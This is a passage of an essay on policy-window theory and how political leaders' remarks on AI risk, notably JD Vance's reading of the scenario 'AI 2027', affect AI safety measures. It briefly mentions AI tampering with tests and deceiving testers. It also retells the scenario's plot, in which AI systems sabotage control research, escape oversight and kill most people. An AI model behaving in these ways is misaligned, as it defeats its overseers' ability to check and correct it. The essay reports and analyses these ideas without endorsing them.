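# How political leaders' public statements on AI risk affect the chances of safety measures

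## What a policy window is and what a leader's words can do to it

In May 2025 JD Vance, the US Vice President, said that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario that sets out, date by date, how AI might develop, with one ending in which AI systems take over from people. Those who wanted the government to guard against such an outcome disagreed about how much the remark mattered. Some thought it meant that safety measures now had a better chance in Washington. Others saw only a politician mentioning something he had read, with no change to any law, order or budget. The same disagreement recurs whenever a senior politician talks about AI escaping human control. Political scientists have long studied the more general question of why governments take up some problems and not others, and how much leaders' words affect that choice.

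Politicians' remarks on AI often conflate a fault (misalignment), a danger (loss of control) and a remedy (a pause). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, as when a system trained to write working code learns to tamper with the tests instead. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Misalignment could lead to loss of control, but a misaligned system that its operators can still switch off has not escaped their control. A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing more capable AI, by one country or company or by several together. A politician can take loss of control seriously and still oppose a pause, for instance because a rival country might not join it.

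### How problems, proposals and politics meet

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of being adopted. The idea comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which has been cited more than 30,000 times, according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon built on a 1972 paper by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, which compared organisations to garbage cans in which problems, solutions and decision-makers are mixed together, and a solution may exist before anyone has found a problem for it.

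Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that mostly develop separately. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes all three. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should address, perhaps after an accident or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, experts develop and compare proposals, and the strongest are workable and thoroughly thought out. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel, interest-group pressure and the public mood. For AI, a model that deceives its testers would belong to the problem stream. A draft law on pre-release testing, in which a government body or outside evaluator examines a new model before the public can use it, would belong to the policy stream, and a new majority in Congress would belong to the politics stream.

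A window opens when the three coincide, but someone still has to join them. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, money or reputation in attaching a proposal they favour to a problem that has just caught attention. They do most of their work before the window opens. The proposal needs to exist already because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, policymakers' attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), a paper about AI policy, gives an example from arms control. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists opposed to anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals, cultivated officials and kept in touch with Soviet scientists. They won over key people in the administration, which helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting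 such systems.

A politician who only voices worry about AI is better described as a "problem broker" than as a policy entrepreneur. The term, which Signé reports, comes from the political scientist Åsa Knaggård. A problem broker works to get a matter recognised as a public problem without pushing a particular answer. This can be very useful to an entrepreneur, but someone other than the broker has to propose the bill. The entrepreneur need not favour safety measures. Khanal and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Signé also covers, call the large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". These companies can promote some issues over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research.

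### What Kingdon's interviews found

Kingdon based his account largely on 247 interviews, which he carried out in four yearly rounds between 1976 and 1979. He spoke to congressional staff, civil servants, political appointees, lobbyists and researchers who dealt with health or transportation in and around the US federal government. He asked which problems were occupying them and their colleagues, and why. Because he went back each year, he could see subjects gain and lose attention. He also added 23 case studies of policies that had or had not got started.

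His interviewees credited the president and the president's appointees with a very strong influence, greater than any other group's, over the agenda, the list of subjects that officials take seriously at a given time. They had much less influence over the alternatives, the particular solutions under consideration, which came mostly from less visible people such as career officials, academics, congressional staff and analysts working for interest groups. A president could, for example, get officials to consider the problem of hospital costs but could not dictate which plans they discussed for dealing with it.

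If this finding applies to AI, a president who speaks about loss of control can probably get the subject discussed, and specialists' drafts will strongly influence whether the discussion is about testing, liability, export controls or a pause. But the finding concerns only two fields of American policy half a century ago, and it rests on insiders' beliefs about influence rather than direct measures of it. It also fits a vice president awkwardly, because the vice president is close to the president but has few powers of their own. And agenda power may depend less on eloquence than it seems to. The White House Transition Project's *Potential of Presidential Leadership* (2020) argues that the essential skill is recognising and exploiting opportunities rather than creating them through persuasion. Statistical studies of presidential influence can test this view better than interviews can.

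### Why windows close

Policy windows often close for undramatic reasons. The Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, reproduces a summary of Kingdon that lists several: people think someone has fixed the problem, or decide that the effort is going nowhere; the crisis passes; a key person leaves; no single proposal emerges. In the United States, support for stricter gun laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges. Congress has not enacted universal background checks, even though they have drawn over 90% support. The chapter quotes Kingdon as saying that people who miss an opening "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone has used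 them.

A shocking event does not reliably open a policy window. Signé recounts Thomas Birkland's 1998 finding that an event's effect depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. The causes and harms of losing control of an AI system seem unclear. Specialists dispute how it would happen, and after an incident they might well dispute whether control had been lost.

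Getting a subject taken up does not guarantee that a measure will pass. In 2015, Herweg and colleagues proposed splitting Kingdon's window in two, which Signé treats as correcting a weakness in the original theory, which dealt mainly with agendas. During an "agenda window", a problem and a solution come together and produce a proposal. During a "decision window", the proposal's backers have to win over party leaders, gather enough votes and get past any vetoes. In Øvald's 2024 revision, the agenda window produces only a commitment to do something, and the bargaining over what to do comes afterward. A speech about AI risk could succeed completely at the agenda stage without affecting the decision stage.

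### What politicians can say and what they can enact

The policy window is easy to confuse with the Overton window, which is the range of positions a politician can take without seeming extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, an American think tank. If, after a year of alarming headlines, senators of both parties can call for a pause in training the most capable AI models without seeming extreme, the Overton window has moved. But there is still no policy window for a pause if nobody has drafted a workable law, the relevant committee chair will not schedule a hearing and the president would veto the bill. A policy window can also be open for a measure while talk of AI risk is still outside the Overton window. Congress could add a clause on pre-release testing to a defence bill that it has to pass anyway, at a time when few members would want to give a speech about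 AI takeover.

So a person who says that a leader's remark "opened a window" may mean only that others can now say similar things, which is a real but smaller change. The leader may not even have caused it. Joseph Lehman, the colleague who named the idea after Overton, denied that lawmakers work to shift the window at all. In his view, they find out where it is and move to fit it. This seems too strong for a president with a large and loyal following, but a politician may still talk about AI risk because opinion has already changed.

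The main rival to Kingdon's account is punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy barely changes for long periods and then shifts suddenly. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed it in the early 1990s. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) start from the premise that Congress and the president can deal with only a few high-profile issues at a time, so communities of specialists handle everything else, out of public view and in small steps. An interest that dominates such a community holds a "policy monopoly", which a simple, favourable image of the policy helps to protect. The American civilian nuclear power industry held one while people associated nuclear power with progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents had linked the industry to danger and environmental damage.

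When an issue does break out, small causes can have large effects. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about crime and congressional hearings on crime all rose together in the United States, while many cities had riots. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues use Kingdon's phrase for this and write that a window had opened, so the two theories are compatible. An observer using Kingdon's theory would look at whether a proposal was ready and who joined it to the problem, while one using Baumgartner and Jones's would look at who controlled the issue beforehand and whether a leader's remark damaged the image that kept it under their control.

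For AI, that image might be one of national competition. Stix and Maas noted in 2021 that public framings of AI seemed to be drifting towards competition and "arms races", and warned of a "closing window of opportunity" as the young field's framings and interests hardened. They meant a window of years, compared with the few weeks that gun policy gets. Under punctuated equilibrium theory, even a brief opening could matter so much because the institutions created in a burst of change tend to outlast the attention that produced them. But the theory is based on long records of American policymaking, and AI policy has no comparable record yet, so the theory is more useful here for raising questions than for making predictions.

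### Five things a statement can do

A leader's statement about AI risk can move the problem up the political agenda. Officials who had dismissed loss of control over AI as science fiction then need a position on it, reporters ask for that position, and a committee may hold a hearing. This is the effect that Kingdon's interviews support best. But much depends on how the speaker describes the problem. In a 2024 study that Signé summarises, Schiff found that public discussion of AI on social media influenced attention in Congress when it was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. The study concerns the public's words rather than a leader's, but it gives some reason to doubt that legislators give all talk about AI equal weight.

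A leader's public statement on AI risk can also give subordinates and allies permission to speak. A civil servant or a legislator of the same party who has kept quiet about misalignment can now quote the leader. Outsiders will see little of this, because much of it happens in meetings and drafts. But once a leader has mocked stories of AI takeover, raising them at work becomes a career risk.

A statement can favour one remedy over another. A leader who says that AI could escape human control, and that the country must therefore build it before its rivals do, draws attention to the problem but weakens the case for a pause. Kingdon's results suggest that leaders have less power over the choice of remedy than over the agenda. That is probably true of getting a preferred remedy adopted, but less true of blocking one, since a president can veto a bill and officials rarely spend months on a plan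 that the president has publicly ruled out.

Some statements are meant mainly for a foreign government. A country is unlikely to accept a joint pause unless it thinks the others might, and publicly admitting worry is one way to open that conversation. Kingdon devised his streams for domestic politics in Washington, and they fit this use poorly. A foreign government also has good reason to discount statements that a leader can make without risking or giving up anything.

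Finally, a statement can substitute for action. A grave speech, a promised review or a voluntary pledge may satisfy the people who were demanding a law, and the window closes because they think someone is dealing with the problem. Observers cannot tell on the day of the speech whether it is a substitute for a law or the first step towards one, and must wait to see what happens in the following months.

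### How to test for influence

It is too easy to identify policy windows after the fact, because an analyst can say the window was open if a law passed and closed if it failed. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge long-standing complaints of this kind about research on Kingdon's framework, including the conclusion of a 2016 review of more than 300 articles that analysts "do not all share the same definition of concepts". A claim that a leader's words changed the prospects of a safety measure therefore needs a stricter test, with the same four questions in every case.

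1. What had officials already planned? If an agency had a testing programme in its budget before the leader spoke, the speech did not create the programme, though it may have protected it.
2. What changed after the statement? A new order, bill, office, budget line or negotiating position counts for most. More people using the same phrase counts as well, but as a change in what politicians can say.
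3. Do documents or insiders link the two? A memo that cites the speech is good evidence. Recollections are weaker, because aides like to credit their boss and campaigners like to credit their campaign.
4. What else could explain the change? A new AI model, an accident, an election or pressure from companies may have moved both the leader and the policy.

The last question is usually the hardest. In the crime case, Baumgartner and colleagues had decades of data on press coverage, public opinion and hearings, and they still concluded that nobody could say which was the primary cause, because each influenced the others. The effects of statements about AI are similarly hard to separate from other causes. Finding nothing in answer to the second question is not conclusive either, because a remark may have stopped officials who were about to drop a measure, and nobody else would know unless one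 of them talked or the documents were released.

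## How written scenarios about AI reach senior officials

JD Vance had read *AI 2027* within seven weeks of its publication. Only part of how it reached him is public, but that part helps explain how worries about losing control of AI reach the White House, and what writers risk when they turn those worries into a story.

### Who wrote "AI 2027", and how

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had written a shorter scenario that predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write in the printed edition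 of *AI 2027* that the earlier scenario "aged remarkably well", though they concede on the website that it got many things wrong.

Four people wrote it with him. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen had run the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers of both parties, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. He spent far less time on the project than the others, but Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that he thinks Alexander contributed a great deal to its success.

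The first draft dates from early 2024. The team wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments in an imagined crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They forecast computing power early and used the numbers in the story. Most of the work on when AI would reach each level of ability came late. Lifland told AXRP that this late work mainly explained reasoning the team had already used, because moving the story's dates by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting.

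The authors chose to write a detailed forecast, which is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people something definite to dispute. They tried to get the large matters right, such as the rough date, whether AI would be misaligned and how far the government would step in, and added particulars that they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI systems develop in the story. A busy official who reads the scenario once cannot easily tell which parts the authors would defend and which they added because a story needs particulars.

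### The race and the two endings

Much of the plot takes place inside OpenBrain, an invented American company that stands for whichever firm is in the lead. Through 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up its own research. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leader, who has been suspicious of software companies, decides he can no longer ignore the race. He nationalises Chinese AI research and gathers it around an invented company, DeepCent. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which leaves China only months behind. By the end of the year, AI systems that design their own successors have advanced from automating programming to superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

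In the story, the US government gets involved gradually. OpenBrain keeps officials informed, partly because it wants help protecting its models and partly because it fears how they would react if they later found it had hidden something. Then OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AI systems are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control. Someone resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company executives has to vote on whether to slow down, knowing how close China is.

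In the "race" ending, they carry on, and the misaligned systems build successors with the same goals. Governments give these systems more and more work because any country that refuses would fall behind. Robot factories multiply in special economic zones. The United States and China sign a deal to end their rivalry, without realising that the AI systems on both sides are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design, and its systems turn out to be aligned with humanity, but China's are misaligned.

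Lifland and his co-authors on AI 2027 thought the race ending more likely, and even the better ending, the slowdown, depends on luck. Lifland said they would all accept that nobody in the slowdown ending could have been very confident of success. They tried for a while to write a version with a longer slowdown but gave up because they could not make the international politics believable. They kept two endings partly so that readers would not think them certain of extinction. Having two endings also changes the story for politicians, because survival depends on a vote in which someone with a job like theirs takes part.

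### From a website to the vice president

Journalists retold the story almost immediately. The day after publication, The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran Kevin Roose's *New York Times* column about it. By 15 April, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), a podcast from Lawfare, had brought it to people who follow national security law. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), published on 15 May. Douthat told him that the report had given him about two hours of dark thoughts, after which he went back to tariffs and the new pope.

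Within days, Douthat was in Rome interviewing Vance, who said that he had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest, Kokotajlo, but had not listened to the podcast. The exchange appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #117*. Vance's own word is good evidence that he read the scenario, but how it reached him is not known. An aide may have passed it on after hearing the podcast, a friend in the technology industry may have sent it weeks before, or he may have found it himself. Because Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo, he knew the scenario well enough to follow up when Vance mentioned it.

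An earlier essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, spread in a similar way. Published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, the 165-page essay argued that AI would match human intelligence within a few years and that the United States had to get there before China. Ivanka Trump, who had been an adviser in her father's first administration, praised it on social media, according to a Fortune (2025) profile of Aschenbrenner. The profile also says that policymakers and national security officials eagerly shared the essay, but it names none of them. Ivanka Trump's public praise shows that the essay reached the president's family, but not that he read it or heard about it from her.

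### Why a story gets further than a paper

Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument and that people are more willing to read it to the end. The dates probably help. A politician who reads that AI may one day deceive its makers can leave the matter to a successor, but a president inaugurated in January 2025 would still be in office for everything in the story up to the end of 2028. It also helps that officials recognise the characters' jobs. In the scenario, the Department of Defense signs contracts, the Chinese leader weighs up when to steal a model, and a committee votes. Readers of a technical paper on detecting deception in language models have to work out for themselves who should deal with the problem. Kokotajlo also put his listener in an official's position when he discussed the scenario with Douthat, who doubted that robot factories could go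 up quickly, given zoning rules and supply chains. Kokotajlo asked him to imagine being the president, in a race with China, and hearing superintelligent advisers promise to transform the economy in one year if he cut the regulations.

Stories are also easy to retell. An aide can summarize the plot of *AI 2027* in a two-minute briefing, and a columnist can do it in a paragraph, though both will leave out most of the caveats.

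A less flattering explanation is that officials share whatever puts into words what they already half believe. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had caught the attention of powerful people with a narrative that suited the prevailing view that the United States needed to beat China. An AI governance specialist told Fortune that the essay's ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies and that Aschenbrenner had presented them well. Both explanations may be true, because a good story helps an idea spread and officials may still choose the stories that fit their views.

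Patrick McKenzie, who writes about software and finance, took Vance's remark as a win for essay writing. He argued that senior politicians and their staff will have an "information diet" regardless. If people who know the subject do not write for them, they will get their ideas from a routine news explainer or a pundit on business television. Mowshowitz quoted this argument with approval and wrote that he should probably try harder to produce such essays himself. He said he already wrote some pieces for a particular set of readers, and occasionally for a single reader.

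The argument is sensible but limited. It rests on two essays that happened to reach politicians, and Fortune notes that most long essays on AI risk are forgotten after a short debate on a specialist forum. It also concerns only what politicians take in. Older cases provide more evidence on whether they act as a result.

### Two presidents and two films

On 4 June 1983, at Camp David, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's 2016 history of cyber war, Reagan summarised the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan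 signed NSDD-145, a national security directive that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computer systems.

The evidence that the film influenced policy is unusually strong, because the viewing is dated, witnesses heard Reagan's question, the country's most senior military officer answered it, and a directive on the same subject followed fifteen months later. But the film was not the only cause. NSDD-145 replaced a directive on telecommunications security that Jimmy Carter had signed in 1977, and the Defense Department had set up a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. In the summer of 1983, it emerged that teenagers from Milwaukee had broken into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and elsewhere. Reagan's question most likely sped up work that specialists already wanted to do, and gave it a president's backing. Without the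 film there would probably still have been a directive, though perhaps a later or weaker one.

The case also fits Kingdon's finding that presidents influence the agenda more than the solutions. The idea of putting an intelligence agency in charge of civilian computers came from officials, not from *WarGames*. Congress disliked it enough to pass a law in 1987 that gave much of the job to a civilian agency. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had been warning about insecure networks since he wrote a technical paper on them in 1967, and the film brought his concern to the president sixteen years after that paper.

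The evidence about Joe Biden is much weaker. In October 2023 his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David, and that the film gave him more to worry about if he was not worried already. The agency published this as Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard a demonstration of voice cloning. The film may have strengthened Biden's interest, but it is very unlikely to have prompted the order, because it reached American cinemas only on 12 July and the White House had announced by 21 July that it was drafting one. The account also comes from an aide who was promoting the order.

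The evidence that Vance read *AI 2027* is as good as the evidence that Reagan saw *WarGames*, but Vance is not known to have asked an official for an answer, as Reagan did with Vessey.

### The trouble with a date in the title

When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, or mode, for the arrival of AI that could do all human work. Their medians, the years by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and spreads most of the rest over the following decades thinks the event will probably come after 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and he told Douthat so six weeks after publication, but few people remembered that. Lifland admits that the title helped to fix attention on the date, more than the team had expected.

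So when Kokotajlo began to give dates around 2030, it looked like a retreat. Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that he and Kokotajlo now agreed that human-level AI would probably not arrive this decade. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it appeared. He did not deny that events could go that way but thought it far more likely that they would not. He also complained that the country had based its AI policy on a fantasy, that stories of imminent superintelligence work as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need to raise enormous sums, and that the podcasts that influence the White House would not let him reply.

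Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, was angry too and felt that he had been "sold a bill of goods". The phrase is Marcus's, so Krishnan may have put the complaint differently. If the report is accurate, at least one person in the White House besides Vance had noticed the scenario. Marcus offers less support for his larger claim about national policy. He notes that some of the scenario's themes appear in Washington's talking points, but competition with China was among those talking points long before April 2025.

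In January 2026, AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that articles in the *Guardian* and other newspapers contained substantial errors. Several had compared the old modal year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Some had also attributed Lifland's forecasts, which give later dates, to Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median for AI better than top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks had moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030. Kokotajlo still gave such AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A pseudonymous critic called titotal also found faults in the model behind the dates, and the team corrected some of them and apologised for a misleading graph.

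Since then the forecasts have moved back towards the original. By the middle of 2026 the team judged that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) date to late July, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research, a slightly different milestone. Marcus's claim that the forecast had been postponed therefore looks premature, but his complaint about how officials use such documents still has force. Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence comes in, but an official who has repeated a date in a meeting looks foolish when it changes. A headline about a postponed doomsday can also help to close a policy window, because it suggests that the problem has gone away.

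### Do stories about a race encourage one?

Some of the harshest criticism of Aschenbrenner's essay came from people who share his belief that very powerful AI is close. A former strategist in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement Aschenbrenner came from, told Fortune that people in the movement were annoyed with him for promoting a "race to AGI" that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans in all areas.) The argument is that if American officials speed up because they believe China is racing, Chinese officials will see this and speed up too, making the belief true. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, admired the essay but feared that people in Washington who wanted faster development whatever the consequences would use it, regardless of what Aschenbrenner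 believed.

*AI 2027* is open to the same charge, although in one of its endings the race kills nearly everyone. A reader can conclude that racing is suicidal, but can equally conclude that the United States needs tighter security and a longer lead, because in the story China steals the model and the Americans can be cautious for a few months only because they are still ahead. Even Mowshowitz, who wants AI development to be much more careful, wrote after Vance's interview that the country might reach a strong enough position to pause, as it does in the scenario. Five days after the scenario was published, Alexander wrote that if AI became good at hacking, it would be bad for people who wanted a pause, because nobody would want to let China's automated hackers get ahead.

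According to its website, AI 2027 is a prediction, "not a recommendation or exhortation". Kokotajlo told Douthat that events of this kind would be "quite bad for humanity". He told 80,000 Hours that the world ought to see what many people in the industry are building and how they expect things to go, including the arms race with China.

A scenario written as a warning may still encourage a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it tempts people to skimp on safety and makes cooperation harder. Scholars of "sociotechnical imaginaries" study a broader version of the problem. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term for visions of a desirable future that a society shares and builds into its institutions. In 2022 Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared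 the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, then offered their own plans as the necessary response. If governments use stories about the future this way, they may well adopt a scenario's urgency and ignore its warning.

None of this research measures a single scenario's effect on a government, and it is hard to judge what the government would have done without that scenario. Washington was restricting chip sales to China by 2022 and would have seen AI as a contest even without Kokotajlo's forecast. If a race was coming, leaving it out would also have made the forecast less accurate. Such stories seem more likely to harden an existing view than to create one, but they could still influence an official who has not made up their mind.

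### "Plan A": a remedy as well as a warning

On 9 July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in AI Futures Project's announcement post, *AI 2040*. It is again a story with dated events, but this time the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would.

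The scenario centres on a deal between the United States and China. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them into data centres that inspectors from both sides can audit, so neither has to trust the other. China agrees because it shares some of the fears about AI and because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The two countries then let AI improve under a shared limit and stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. They use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like this a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the risk of catastrophe would be about 15%.

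In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) says Kokotajlo described the plan to him as a "floor". When politicians propose banning data centres, or cutting safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask whether they have any idea where their approach would lead, and whether that idea is as good as Plan A. Alexander also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. This is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows. *AI 2027* could make officials see a problem, but it offered no proposal for them to adopt. With Plan A, the group is trying to have one ready, as policy entrepreneurs do.

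The group clearly had politicians in mind. Alexander says the group moved a passage about auctioning off galaxies out of the main text because it might put off "fancy Washington policymakers". He says somebody also warned him not to write "UBI", for universal basic income, so the story has a "citizen's dividend" instead. Kokotajlo said in the comments under the group's announcement that he had been reluctant to say much about enhancing human intelligence, partly because it would "raise a lot of hackles".

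It is unclear whether politicians read written scenarios about AI. In a discussion thread that Tremlett (2026) opened under the title *AI 2040* on a forum for effective altruists, the first commenter had "always struggled to understand who these are supposed to be for" and thought the writing too strange to persuade anyone who spends the day on ordinary politics. Another commenter guessed that politicians' staff read it and that it raises its authors' standing, so that officials are more likely to ask them for advice. That seems the better account of how a scenario would influence officials. One that runs to 2040 and has more than a dozen supplements may influence a senator who never finishes it, because the senator's staff know whom to call for advice.

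The plan has drawn objections from opposite directions. Semafor reports that people who want AI to develop faster have dismissed its premise that superintelligence is so dangerous. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and under the plan the economy would grow at an unprecedented pace. A commenter on the announcement objected that watching data centres would not save anyone if researchers could still publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, but that gagging researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The plan is also very large, and includes a treaty with China, which a legislator cannot introduce as a bill. In August 2026 the group followed the plan with tentative proposals for domestic regulation, which are closer in scale to what Congress passes.

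The commenter who defended the scenarios pointed to Senator Bernie Sanders' interview with Kokotajlo, and doubted it would have happened if Kokotajlo had not written the first scenario. On 3 September 2026 Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Plan A has no permanent ban, since in its story people build superintelligence in 2040. Sanders proposed a different remedy, so if Kokotajlo influenced the bill at all, he probably did so by making the danger vivid.

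## Vance's May 2025 remarks on AI 2027 and the dispute over their meaning

JD Vance gave a speech in Paris that many people took as the Trump administration's dismissal of AI safety. Three months later, in May 2025, he told Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. The meaning of that interview depends partly on how far it departed from the speech.

### The Paris speech

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. It was his first major policy speech as vice president, according to PBS. He opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), lasted about fifteen minutes and made four main points: the United States would keep its lead and supply its friends, excessive regulation could kill a young industry, American AI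 had to stay free of ideological bias, and AI would make workers more productive without replacing them. In a passage about energy, Vance delivered the line that people remembered, saying that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by power plants and chip factories.

He also gave a reason to distrust people who ask for safety rules, saying that those who demand regulation most aggressively are very often companies that already dominate the market. Governments, he said, should ask whether a proposed rule would help the public or the company. Near the end he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but incredible tools for liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits the theft and misuse of AI, which he promised to block, but not loss of control, because a sabre cannot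 turn on the person holding it. He then added that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", only that "focus matters".

Miles Brundage drew a fair amount from that last remark in *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote at the Paris airport. Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and left partly so that people would take his views more seriously. He found it plausible that Vance would accept safety rules if they were light, dealt only with the most extreme risks and did not serve Big Tech. He inferred this by elimination, since Vance had played down the other risks. He admitted that he was reading between the lines and that Vance had not quite said he was open to any new regulation. The promise to protect AI from theft also encouraged him, because he expected support for security to last longer in Washington than support for safety, which had gained a bad reputation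 in some circles.

In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford agreed with Vance about much, including overregulation in Europe. But he thought Vance was wrong to treat safety as mainly a Big Tech ploy, since the large companies mostly lobby against regulation. He also expected the consensus on AI to look quite different again by 2026.

Vance's supporters paid less attention to the qualification. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation. The newsletter From the New World, whose author regards the AI safety movement as a front for a few billionaires and one AI company, said the speech had exceeded all expectations. It also credited Vance and his colleagues with expanding the Overton window, which in this case meant making concerns about AI easier to dismiss. People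 who worry about AI tend to hope that leaders will make those concerns easier to voice.

The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 countries, including China, signed. The refusal is weaker evidence of hostility to safety than it looks. Britain also declined, partly because it thought the text did not address the harder questions about national security, and Wildeford, who wanted much more attention to the dangers, was glad that neither country signed. Vance's speech is better evidence because it put him on record against regulation, though it left him just enough room to worry about extreme risks later without contradicting himself.

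### What Vance told Douthat

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome on 19 May 2025, the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, and the *New York Times* published the interview two days later as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Most of the hour was about religion, immigration and trade, with a few minutes on AI near the end. Douthat introduced the subject through the Pope, who had taken his name from Leo XIII, the pope who worked out a Catholic response to the industrial era. He asked how likely AI was to bring a profound economic revolution while Trump and Vance were in office and, since his previous guest had predicted doom, how much Vance worried about the downsides. Douthat said he meant the cultural downsides, not the apocalyptic ones, so it would be unfair to criticize Vance for not beginning with AI takeover.

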